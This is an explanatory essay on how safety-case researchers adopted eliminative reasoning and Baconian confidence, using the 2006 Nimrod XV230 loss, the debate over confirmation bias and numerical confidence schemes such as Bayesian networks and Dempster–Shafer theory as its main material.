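# Why safety and software assurance researchers turned to eliminative reasoning

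## Safety cases, confidence and reasoning by elimination

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers use the broader term assurance case for arguments about other properties, such as security or reliability. The approach developed largely in Britain, and companies now write such cases for oil platforms, railways, military equipment, cars and some medical devices.

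A safety case can persuade its readers and still be wrong. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in 2006, critics argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs. From 2012, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute proposed judging a safety case by the reasons for doubt that its authors have found and removed. They took the idea from philosophy, where this kind of reasoning is called eliminative induction.

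The organisation responsible for a risk normally produces the safety case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study by Graydon and Holloway (2016), describes the steps. The organisation sets up a safety management system, identifies the hazards, and chooses and implements controls for them. The safety case then documents the hazards, the controls and the grounds for thinking the controls are adequate, such as test reports and analyses of how failures could combine. An assessor, who may be a customer, a regulator or a third party, reads the case and decides whether the system is safe enough. For a British offshore platform, the operator submits the case and the regulator must accept it. Engineers who later modify the system also read the case to learn what the system's safety depends on.

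### From prescribed measures to argued cases

Early safety laws usually identified a hazard and prescribed a remedy. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine at Hartley Colliery in England broke and blocked the mine's only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Legislators then required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. The computer scientist John Rushby recounts this history in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015). Such rules can work well against a kind of accident that has already happened, but they do little to prevent new kinds of failure, which become the main concern as systems grow more complex and less like their predecessors.

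In 1972 a British government committee under Lord Robens reviewed the law on health and safety at work. Graydon and Holloway report that it found two faults in prescriptive regulation. Employers complied without thinking and so missed chances to reduce risk, and making law was so slow that prescribed measures were often out of date before they took effect, or soon after. The committee argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods to industry.

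Accidents pushed governments in the same direction. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and an accident at Seveso in Italy released a large quantity of dioxin. The European Community responded with a directive requiring operators of hazardous plants to produce a "safety report". Britain's offshore oil industry stayed under an older permit system until 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended safety cases built around goals, and the government introduced them. Within a decade, according to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in Britain had fallen by more than 75%, but a before-and-after figure cannot separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes in the industry after the disaster.

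Under a prescriptive standard, a committee decides in advance what evidence is enough. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets out 71 objectives for the most critical software without explicitly explaining why meeting them makes the software fit to fly. With a safety case, the developer chooses the evidence and has to explain why it is enough. The explanation suits the particular system better than a general standard could, but Rushby's largest concern was that perhaps only the developer and the regulator ever review it, whereas many experts scrutinise an industry-wide guideline.

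### The shape of an argument

Early safety cases were long prose documents, and reviewers had trouble finding the argument in them. In 1995 three researchers, among them Tim Kelly and John McDermid of the University of York, reported that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial cases to extract the argument. Kelly and colleagues at York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents the argument as a diagram. Rectangles hold claims, circles hold evidence, and parallelograms hold the strategy for breaking a claim into smaller ones. A small diamond under a claim marks it as unfinished. Arrows run down from each claim to its support and can be read as "because".

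The Software Engineering Institute group first set out its proposal in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012), which starts with a very small GSN tree. The top claim is that the system is safe. The two claims below it are that the developers have eliminated hazard A and that they have eliminated hazard B. Two items of evidence support the claim about hazard A, and one supports the claim about hazard B.

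The diagram does not show why the absence of hazards A and B should make the system safe. The missing step is a general rule, which Goodenough and colleagues put roughly as follows: if the developers have eliminated all hazards, the system is safe. The tree lists only two hazards, so the argument works only if no others matter, and no box contains that claim or any evidence for it. The lower arrows also depend on unstated rules, such as the rule that clean test results mean a hazard is gone. A reviewer could check every box and find nothing wrong without considering the rules that connect them.

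### Whether a claim is true, and how far to believe it

Whether a system is safe is a separate question from how much confidence its safety case justifies. The system may be safe even though the case is muddled and half the evidence is missing. A careful, well-supported case may also reach a false conclusion because everybody overlooked the same hazard.

Nobody can directly observe that a system is safe, so an assessor has to judge the strength of the argument that it is. For the most critical systems, testing alone cannot establish safety. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of commercial aircraft. Without other information, testers would need well over 100 years of continuous operation, even if they ran 1,000 copies of a system at once. Assessors therefore rely on other evidence and on inductive reasoning about it, in which the evidence can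 strongly support the conclusion without proving it. Logic provides a clear test for a proof, but Rushby points out that there is no generally accepted way to grade an argument that falls short of one.

Researchers also disagree about what confidence is. For Bloomfield and Rushby, it is a degree of belief expressible as a probability. An assessor who is 95% confident that a system has no critical faults thinks there is a 5% chance that it has some. Goodenough and colleagues instead distinguished justification for a claim, which the argument and its evidence provide, from justification for *believing* the claim, which comes from finding reasons to doubt it and showing that those reasons do not hold. On this view, confidence has little or nothing to do with how likely the claim is to be true. In later slides, Goodenough defined confidence as "absence of doubt" (Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence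 About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*).

The choice affects what an assessor learns. A probability helps someone weigh the chance of an accident against the benefit of putting a system into service, but on its own it does not show where the weak points are. A list of unresolved doubts shows where more work is needed, but not how likely an accident is.

### Induction by elimination

In the most familiar form of inductive reasoning, people become more confident in a claim as they find cases that support it. For example, someone who sees a hundred white swans grows more confident that all swans are white. Philosophers call this enumerative induction. In eliminative induction, people look for ways the claim could be false and try to rule them out.

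*Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) uses an experiment on bees to explain why repeating the same test has limited value. The zoologist Karl von Frisch wanted to know whether bees can tell colours apart, so he tested whether they would return to a transparent source of sugar on a piece of blue cardboard. Each return was a favourable case, but the bees might have been finding the food by its smell or shape. Von Frisch therefore varied the shape, odour and other features of the food source to see whether any of them explained the bees' success better than colour did. Repeating the same test may expose a mistake in the first result, but it cannot show that a claim holds in circumstances that nobody has yet tried.

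Eliminative reasoning goes back to Francis Bacon. In *The New Organon* (*Novum Organum*, 1620), he dismissed induction from lists of positive instances as "a childish affair" and called for a method that works through rejections and exclusions. The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the idea its modern form in a series of books from 1970 onwards.

Eliminative reasoning changes how engineers interpret test results in a safety case. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein argue in their 2013 paper *Eliminative Induction* that a successful test is meaningless by itself and counts only when someone can name the doubt it removes. Ten thousand successful runs at room temperature don't address the doubt that the system might fail in the cold, but a single run in a freezer at least begins to. A statistician would object to part of this. If the runs are a fair sample of how people will use the system,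 ten thousand successes are better evidence of a low failure rate than a hundred. A proponent of eliminative reasoning would reply that engineers then also have to defend the claim that the sample is fair, since the test conditions may not match real use.

Cohen held that the two styles of reasoning go with two kinds of probability. He called the ordinary kind, which runs from 0 for something impossible to 1 for something certain, Pascalian, after the mathematician Blaise Pascal. He called the other kind Baconian. In assurance, a Baconian probability records how many of the identified doubts about a claim have been eliminated. Researchers write it i|n and read it "i out of n", so 2|4 means that two of four identified doubts have been eliminated. It does not reduce to one half or mean a 50% chance. Cohen himself used such figures to rank how well evidence supports comparable claims, and Graydon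 warns that counting doubts departs significantly from that use.

A Pascalian probability of zero for "the system is safe" means that the system cannot be safe, whereas a Baconian zero means only that nobody has ruled anything out yet. The philosopher Isaac Levi draws this contrast in a memoir of Cohen (Levi (2008), in *Laurence Jonathan Cohen*). The Pascalian probabilities of a claim and its opposite must add up to 1, so less belief in one means more belief in the other. Their Baconian probabilities can both be zero, which suits a new system that nobody has examined, because there is no basis yet for calling it safe or unsafe.

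A record of n|n, the top of the Baconian scale, means only that no identified doubt remains. If somebody later identifies another doubt, the record drops to n|(n+1).

### Three kinds of defeater

To find the doubts that need eliminating, the Software Engineering Institute group borrowed a method from the study of defeasible reasoning, which gives good grounds for a conclusion that new information can still overturn. Goodenough and colleagues write its general form as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and R, S and T are exceptions. The list ends in dots because nobody ever knows all the exceptions. Each exception is a defeater, a reason to doubt the argument.

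The group's 2013 paper explains the kinds of defeater with the argument "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird". The argument has a premise (Tweety is a bird), a conclusion (Tweety can fly) and an unstated rule (if something is a bird, it can fly). Each kind of defeater attacks a different part.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example | What follows if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety is a penguin | The claim is false |
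| Undermining | The evidence or premise | Tweety is really a bat | The premise is false, and the claim may be true or false |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Tweety is a juvenile | The premise is true, but the claim is in doubt |

If Tweety is a bat, the conclusion that Tweety can fly is true, because bats fly, but the argument gives it no support. Justifying belief in the conclusion would require a new argument, even though someone checking only whether it is true would find nothing to correct.

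The scheme draws on three philosophers of argument. Stephen Toulmin, in a 1958 book, held that formal logic misrepresents how people argue in practice, and that the step from data to conclusion often needs its own defence. John Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters, and Henry Prakken drew attention to undermining defeaters. Rushby calls Toulmin's influence on assurance unfortunate, because Toulmin was concerned with disputes in areas such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not share premises, and gave up the principle that reasoning can be checked separately from its subject matter. Rushby nevertheless recommends a systematic search for defeaters, and compares a defeater in an argument to a hazard in a system.

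All three kinds apply to the small tree about hazards A and B. If one item of evidence is a test report, and the engineers tested an earlier version of the system, that undermines the evidence. If an inspector finds a third hazard, C, which nobody has dealt with, that rebuts the claim that the system is safe, and the developers must change the system or narrow the claim. If the inspector finds no new hazard but learns that the team spent a single afternoon looking for hazards, that undercuts the argument. The system may be safe, but the rule about "all hazards" no longer justifies drawing the conclusion from the evidence, and the remedy is a better search.

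One can go on raising doubts like these forever, and Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that most people find this disturbing at first. They reply that every safety case is open to revision and its authors always stop somewhere, and that writing the doubts down lets a reviewer see where they stopped and object. However, people must still judge whether a further doubt is credible, and the first to do so are usually those who built the case.

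## The Nimrod loss and the charge of confirmation bias, 2006 to 2014

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, XV230, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, finished about eighteen months earlier, listed a fire hazard at the pipe that set the aircraft alight, but nobody had dealt with the hazard. Critics of safety cases have cited the accident ever since as an example of confirmation bias.

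### The fire on XV230

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft developed from the De Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. XV230 was the first to enter RAF service, in October 1969. *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, gives a timeline of its last flight. The crew refuelled from a tanker aircraft and turned towards the area they were to watch. Eleven minutes after refuelling, they reported warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire had broken through the pressure hull. The crew put on oxygen masks, turned for Kandahar, declared an emergency and began to descend. Their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning, and soon afterwards a Harrier pilot flying above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

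Enemy forces in the area cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, though investigators had photographs and some recording equipment. An RAF Board of Inquiry concluded that fuel had escaped and ignited on a hot pipe. In December 2007 the Defence Secretary ordered a wider review under the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

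The pipe was the cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from the engines through a compartment next to one of the fuel tanks. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and that a leak from a coupling between fuel pipes was the next most likely source. If he was right about the overflow, no part of the aircraft need have broken. The fuel would have come out of a relief valve that was working as intended, run back along the fuselage and seeped into the compartment, according to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* from the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the Ministry of Defence set up after the review.

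The danger lay in the design and had built up in three stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. In about 1979 British Aerospace added a cooling pack that used hot air from the duct, and in about 1989 it made the in-flight refuelling equipment permanent.

### How the safety case went wrong

The Ministry of Defence required safety cases for military aircraft from September 2002. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun in April 2001, lasted until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases, and the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, a group inside the ministry, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

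By then the Nimrod had been flying for more than 30 years, and Haddon-Cave found that nearly everyone involved assumed it was "safe anyway". They saw the safety case as a record of what they already believed, so it became a paperwork exercise.

Their assumption was an enumerative induction in which each safe landing, like each sighting of a white swan, counted as one more favourable case. Even if this kind of reasoning is accepted, the evidence was weak. The permanent refuelling equipment had been in place for only about half of those years, so the earlier flights were not evidence that it was safe. The aircraft were also ageing. The Military Aviation Authority lists three earlier Nimrod losses, one of them after a fire that the crew could not put out, although none had the same cause as the loss of XV230.

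The safety case also contained plain factual errors about the part of the aircraft where the fire began. The authority's manual describes four of them.

| What the safety case stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had no such system |
| The crew used the cross-feed duct only when starting engines | The duct was routinely in use throughout flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
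| Insulation kept the surface of the hot-air ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

Anyone who flew or maintained Nimrods could have corrected most of these statements. But the operators at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, did not know the original safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, gave full access to it. The claim about fire suppression probably did the most harm, because a reader who believed it had less reason to keep thinking about fire.

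When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, a catastrophic fire involving the cross-feed duct. According to Haddon-Cave, the company gave its customer the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team failed to read the company's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them.

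The project team then graded the outstanding hazards itself and marked H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later told the inquest that the team had rated an explosion in the compartment "improbable", and that a higher rating would have led to further action. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted that it had not followed its own procedures properly and apologised "unreservedly".

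### From safety cases to "Risk Cases"

Writers have drawn opposite lessons from the review. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports that the review named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites the same review as evidence that safety cases are crucial, provided people use them well.

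Haddon-Cave's text partly supports both. He wrote that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have exposed the fire risks and prevented the loss, and he called the exercise the best opportunity to do so. He also thought that military safety cases in general no longer served their purpose. In his view, they had produced a culture of "paper safety" and given people a false sense of security, which made them dangerous in themselves.

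He listed twelve common shortcomings. Many concern management, such as documents that were too long, outside consultants who wrote them without seeing the aircraft, and auditors who checked the process but ignored the substance. Two are closer to the charge of bias. Safety cases written only for compliance tended to give the answer that the customer or designer wanted. Authors also argued that a platform was safe when they should have asked why its hazards might make it unsafe, which turned their cases into "self-fulfilling prophesies".

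Tim Kelly, who had helped to develop Goal Structuring Notation, had already described these problems in a January 2008 article listing seven safety-case traps. One was the "apologetic" safety case, written after the design is final, whose writers explain away each awkward finding because a redesign would cost too much. Another was an imbalance of skills, in which an organisation has people who can build an argument but nobody who can find its flaws. Haddon-Cave thought Kelly's article should be compulsory reading.

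He recommended keeping the documents but bringing them in-house, making them shorter and more focused, and calling them "Risk Cases". He meant the new name to turn authors' attention from proving safety to managing risk. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists his six criteria, which spell SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite. The Military Aviation Authority adopted much of the advice but not the name. Its manual still uses the term "Air System Safety Case" and defines it as a compelling case that the system is safe.

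Civil nuclear inspectors had seen similar habits. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) warns its inspectors about safety cases that reflect a "good news culture", in which authors play down difficulties or argue them away. It adds that when these authors call on expert judgement, the experts usually support the claim. It advises inspectors to assume that a plant is unsafe until someone shows that it is safe. A regulator's list of faults shows that they recur, but not how often, because it omits the cases in which inspectors found nothing wrong.

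### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents in complex systems, turned these complaints into an argument about psychology in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). At the time, Americans were debating whether to adopt safety cases offshore after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Her argument can be set out in five steps.

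1. The author of a safety case has a goal, which is to show that the system is safe.
2. People tend to look for evidence that fits their goal, and to read ambiguous evidence in its favour.
3. The author therefore collects different evidence, and interprets it differently, from someone trying to show that the same system is unsafe.
4. A reviewer who receives the finished argument tends to accept its framing and to miss whatever the author left out.
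5. The system's designers already have reasons to think their design is safe, so a safety engineer who repeats those reasons adds little. The engineer's contribution comes from the opposite attitude.

Leveson concluded that analysts should try to show that the system is unsafe. If they try seriously and fail, that is some evidence that the system is safe.

For the fourth step she drew on an experiment from the 1970s by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein. They showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with some of the main reasons missing. Most people barely noticed the omission, and experienced mechanics did little better. Someone reviewing a safety case that omits a hazard is in much the same position.

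The weakest step in the argument is inferring how a safety case's author will behave from the author's goal. Safety engineers do more than write the safety case. They are supposed to begin by identifying ways the system could cause harm, and the Nimrod analysts did identify hazard H73. A company could tell one group to look for hazards and another to write up the results. Leveson would reply that the second group's goal affects the first group's work, because everyone knows which answer the customer expects. That is plausible for the Nimrod, where the expected answer was clear from the start.

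### What the psychology supports

The British psychologist Peter Wason published the classic experiment on this kind of reasoning in 1960 as *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*. He framed it as a test of whether people reason by enumeration or by elimination. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when highly confident.

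Most students guessed something like "numbers that go up by two" and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12 or 20, 22, 24. Wason told them each time that the set fit his rule, and they grew more confident. His rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students named the rule without first announcing a wrong one. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have shown at once that "up by two" was too narrow, but students would have had to test a set that their guess ruled out.

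Many writers took this result as proof that people try to confirm what they believe. In 1987 the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha offered a different explanation, that the students had used a "positive test strategy", testing cases in which they expected the answer yes. This is often a sensible way to look for mistakes. It failed here because Wason's rule was broader than the obvious guess, so every set that fitted the guess also fitted the rule. With a narrower rule, such as "even numbers that go up by two and stay below 20", the same strategy would soon have produced a no.

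The dangerous mistake in a safety case is usually a claim broader than the truth, the opposite of the mistake in Wason's task. Engineers claim that a system is safe throughout its intended use when it is safe in only part of it. Tests within the intended use can expose that mistake if the engineers cover enough of the range and believe a bad result when they get one. On the Nimrod, the bad results already existed in decades of records of leaking fuel couplings, but the safety case did not use them. This selective attention is closer to what Leveson described than to what Wason's students did, and the students had no employer or customer hoping for a particular answer.

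Shortly before the Nimrod was lost, William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues searched three safety arguments from industry for faulty reasoning. One supported a plan to reduce the vertical distance between airliners over Europe, and another supported a proposed nuclear waste repository in Switzerland. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), they combined the fallacies they found with lists from logic textbooks to make a catalogue for people who write and review safety cases.

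Several entries fit the Nimrod case closely. "Arguing from ignorance" means treating the lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. "Ignoring available counter-evidence" describes what happened to the leak records. The study shows that weak arguments got into serious safety documents, but three examples cannot show how common they are. The study also cannot show why a fallacy appears in a document, because the writer may have been biased or hurried, or may have had a good reason and explained it badly. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), Chris Hobbs, an engineer at the software company QNX, tested whether the notation makes a difference.

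### The replies

In early February 2014, engineers and academics argued about Leveson's claim on a mailing list for system safety specialists, in a thread called *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. In Andrew Rae's summary, Leveson worried that a safety case draws regulators into the mindset of the people who wrote it, when regulators ought to act as adversaries. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University who works on accident analysis, asked in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from the bias if it is such a big problem.

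Ladkin meant designated engineering representatives, whom the American aviation regulator authorises to approve designs on its behalf. Many of them work for the manufacturer whose designs they check. Their circumstances seem ideal for producing bias, yet civil aviation has an excellent safety record. The comparison has limits. These engineers check designs against detailed rules, which Leveson could say protect them from bias, and the safety record has many other causes. Still, anyone who thinks the pressure to find a system safe must corrupt the assessment has to explain why civil aviation is so safe.

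A longer reply in the thread *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) came from someone who knew many assessors who worked with safety cases and saw no systematic bias among them. Some companies presented the same case for the same equipment to both civil aviation authorities and regulators who require safety cases, and the writer saw no reason for the two sets of assessors to behave differently. This is one experienced person's impression, and an assessor who shares a bias with colleagues would have difficulty noticing it.

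The same author did see a bias in one place, and blamed it on the wording of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. The standard allows companies to reuse old software on the ground that it is "proven in use", and the author considered the evidence it requires weak. The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" had much the same basis, a long period of service that nobody had examined closely. The author also argued that "confirmation bias" should keep its original use and not become a general explanation for why a certain type of regulation might fail.

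Other participants thought the problem was real but had little to do with safety cases. A rail engineer who had spent three years on a 50-person project found the safety case a clear way to communicate with the rail authority. The engineer also found it useful for checking that the team had closed every hazard as people came and went. The engineer called confirmation bias a natural human failing, and according to a message in the thread, any regulatory regime is vulnerable to it. For example, an inspector using a checklist may also want to find every item satisfied.

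One participant tried to list the propositions in dispute, most of which depended on how an industry applied the approach. The participant singled out one as a scientific disagreement: whether an explicit safety argument increases confirmation bias and so makes good review harder. Researchers could test this by giving some reviewers only the evidence about a system and others the same evidence arranged as an argument, then comparing how many planted faults each group finds. As evidence, the participants had anecdotes from their own industries.

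Peter Wilkinson had answered Leveson earlier and at greater length, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* (2011, revised 2014). He had helped to develop the safety-case regime for Britain's offshore industry after Piper Alpha and was then the main architect of Australia's offshore regulator, so he was defending partly his own work. He agreed that it is hard to provide evidence that something is safe, but said that prescriptive rules have the same problem, since they amount to a promise that whoever follows them will be safe. He also accepted the point about confirmation bias, and said it was why Britain and Australia put so much weight on rigorous challenge by a well-qualified regulator, which he thought Leveson had neglected.

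Wilkinson had good reason to question Leveson's evidence. She had written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates, and he pointed out that she gave no source. Rushby reported a fall in British offshore accidents, which counts against her claim, whatever caused the fall. Wilkinson cited a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the British offshore rules had improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before they prepared a safety case. The review found mixed opinions about safety culture and disagreement about cost. But it covered *perceived* benefits and disadvantages, and people who have invested in safety cases may well perceive benefits.

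Major accidents are too rare for simple comparisons, and nobody can count the disasters that a safety case prevented. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, three safety researchers at the University of York, where much of the method originated, later acknowledged that little empirical evidence supports its claimed benefits. They dismissed some objections as resting on false premises, such as that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but they called the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. They also noted that people could ask the same questions about evidence of every other safety activity. The lack of evidence is therefore no reason to prefer prescriptive rules. It is no reason to prefer Leveson's proposal either, since nobody had shown that trying to prove a system unsafe makes it safer.

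### What a search for counterevidence would have caught

From Haddon-Cave's findings, one can ask which of the Nimrod failures a deliberate search for doubts would have prevented. Any answer relies on hindsight and on a single accident, which people studied because it happened.

The false statements about the aircraft are the errors that eliminative reasoning would most likely have caught. A reviewer who asked what would disprove the claim that a coupling leaks once in a million flying hours would naturally have checked the maintenance records, which contradicted it. The records were an undermining defeater. A flight engineer, if asked, would have corrected the claim that the duct was hot only when the engines were starting. However, ordinary checking would have found these errors too. Haddon-Cave himself proposed involving air and ground crews, and a conventional safety case written with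 their help would probably have got the facts right.

The overflow during refuelling is a better example for Leveson, because the safety case did not mention it and missed the possibility that fuel from the relief valve could travel back into the compartment. Earlier flights had shown that the valve could release fuel during refuelling, and that fuel running along the outside of the fuselage could re-enter through joints and seals. An analyst who looked for any possible way to get fuel onto the hot duct would have had a fair chance of finding this route, and a better chance than one working through a standard list of hazards. But finding it would still have depended on good knowledge of the aircraft and of past incident reports, and the Nimrod safety case was prepared with too little of either.

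H73 is harder to fit into the argument because analysts had already identified the danger and given it a number. The Software Engineering Institute researchers who proposed eliminative argumentation a few years later would have treated it as an unresolved doubt. With 40% of the hazards open, the claim that the company had dealt with all of them would have had a Baconian record of at most 60|100 for every hundred hazards. The word "Open" already gave the same information, and the officials who needed it did not read the reports, though such a figure on the first page might have alarmed a busy official.

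Confirmation bias also poorly describes some of this conduct. A biased analyst sincerely believes a conclusion and fails to notice the evidence against it. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately hid the number of open hazards from its customer, so someone had noticed them. A method that relies on authors to record their own doubts offers little protection if they choose to hide them.

Requiring somebody to resolve every doubt before the aircraft flew would not have been enough either, because the project team did resolve H73, by grading it "Tolerable". A search for counterevidence would have had to challenge the grading itself. That would have led back to the leak rate, the insulation and the missing fire protection, and the facts about these would have overturned the grading. But someone would have needed the time to ask and the authority to reopen the question.

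QinetiQ had been appointed as independent adviser to provide that challenge, but it sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting. Kelly listed missing critical skills as a trap, Wilkinson emphasised a strong regulator, and mailing-list contributors called for adversarial review. They all assumed that the challenger would do the work, but on the Nimrod programme QinetiQ was a challenger in name only.

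The project team was also short of time and attention. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes years of reorganisation in the Ministry of Defence. The ministry's logistics branch was trying to cut its output costs by 20% between 2000 and 2005/06, while operations in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the demands on the Nimrod fleet. The ministry abolished the post of RAF chief engineer and gave up full airworthiness audits. Haddon-Cave concluded that these pressures partly explained the failures of the project team's managers but did not excuse them.

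The ministry received some of the counterevidence without searching for it. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". In 1998 an official review team had warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do too much with too few people and too few serviceable aircraft, and that its managers would need to watch closely for threats to safety. Notes of a meeting that September to discuss the report describe those concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

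## Attempts to put a number on confidence, 2003 to 2025

The officials who graded the Nimrod's fire hazard "Tolerable" had no agreed way to work out how confident to be in that judgement, though researchers were already looking for one. In 2003 Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood discussed what affects confidence in a safety case but, as Goodenough and colleagues note, did not propose a way to measure it. Others then suggested calculations, in most of which an assessor rates each item of evidence and a formula combines the ratings into a figure for the top claim.

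A regulator could compare a trustworthy confidence figure with a threshold, and a manager could check whether another month of testing would raise it by much. But most engineers used a simpler method. In 2010 Bloomfield and Peter Bishop described practice at the time as "often very pragmatic", with engineers using traffic-light colours to mark the evidence in a diagram.

### Bayesian belief networks

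A Bayesian belief network is a diagram of uncertain statements, with arrows showing which statements bear on which others. In a safety case, the statements are claims and items of evidence. The analyst enters a probability for each item of evidence at the bottom. For each claim above, the analyst fills in a table giving the claim's probability for every combination of true and false statements beneath it. Software then calculates the probability of each claim, working up to the top one.

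The tables double in length with each supporting statement, so a claim with three statements needs eight rows and a claim with ten needs 1,024. When each item of evidence can support the claim on its own, analysts often use a shortcut called noisy-OR. It needs two numbers for each item: how confident the analyst is that the evidence is sound, and how strongly the evidence would support the claim if it were sound.

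Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, give the example of a claim that an algorithm is correct. The analyst is 90% confident that engineers ran and recorded the tests properly. Even sound tests would give the claim only 17% support, because they are unlikely to cover every state the algorithm can reach. There is also a formal proof, which no expert has fully checked. The analyst is only 50% confident in it, but a correct proof would settle the matter. If the two items are independent, the calculation runs as follows:

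- There is a 50% chance that the proof is correct. The claim is then certain, which contributes 0.50.
- There is a 45% chance (0.5 × 0.9) that the proof is wrong but the tests are sound. The claim then has a 17% chance, which contributes 0.45 × 0.17, or about 0.08.
- There is a 5% chance that both are unsound, which contributes nothing.

The total is about 58%. This calculation counts the algorithm as incorrect whenever neither item establishes the claim, even though the algorithm might still be correct. An analyst can allow for that by adding a figure called leakage. If a claim needs all its supporting statements to be true, the analyst uses a similar formula called noisy-AND instead of noisy-OR.

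### Dempster–Shafer schemes

A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that nobody has examined it. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes these two cases. Ayoub and three colleagues proposed a scheme in 2013 in which the assessor divides a total of 1 into three shares. Sufficiency is the belief that the evidence is good enough, insufficiency is the belief that it is not, and uncertainty is the remainder.

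Graydon and Holloway reproduced the scheme's main example, which includes the claim that a hazard has less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. The evidence for this claim is test results and a fault tree analysis, which traces the combinations of failures that could cause the hazard.

| Evidence | Sufficiency | Insufficiency | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
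| Testing | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| Both combined | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |

To combine the rows, the analyst multiplies each share in one by each share in the other. Both items are sufficient in 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 of the total. One is sufficient and the other uncertain in 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.31. That makes 0.66 in favour of the claim. The items contradict each other in 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.19, which the analyst discards. Dividing 0.66 by the remaining 0.81 gives 0.815.

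Two moderately good items therefore give a stronger result than either does alone, partly because the rule discards their disagreement. Ayoub and colleagues then calculated the sufficiency of the top claim, that all hazards are under control, as a weighted average of the results for the individual hazards. The example has one other hazard, with a sufficiency of 0.800, so the top claim gets 0.807.

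### Complaints before 2012

In 2007 Littlewood and David Wright used a Bayesian network to examine how much confidence testing and formal verification together justify in a claim about how often a system will fail. As Goodenough and colleagues summarise the result, the two lines of argument together need not justify more confidence than either alone, and in theory can justify less. Engineers often assume otherwise, expecting a second, different line of argument to add confidence just as a backup system makes a machine more reliable.

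This can happen when one line of argument casts doubt on something the other relies on. For example, a team might test software against its specification and then try to verify the software mathematically. If the verification suggests that the specification is wrong, the successful tests lose much of their value, and the team may end up less confident than before.

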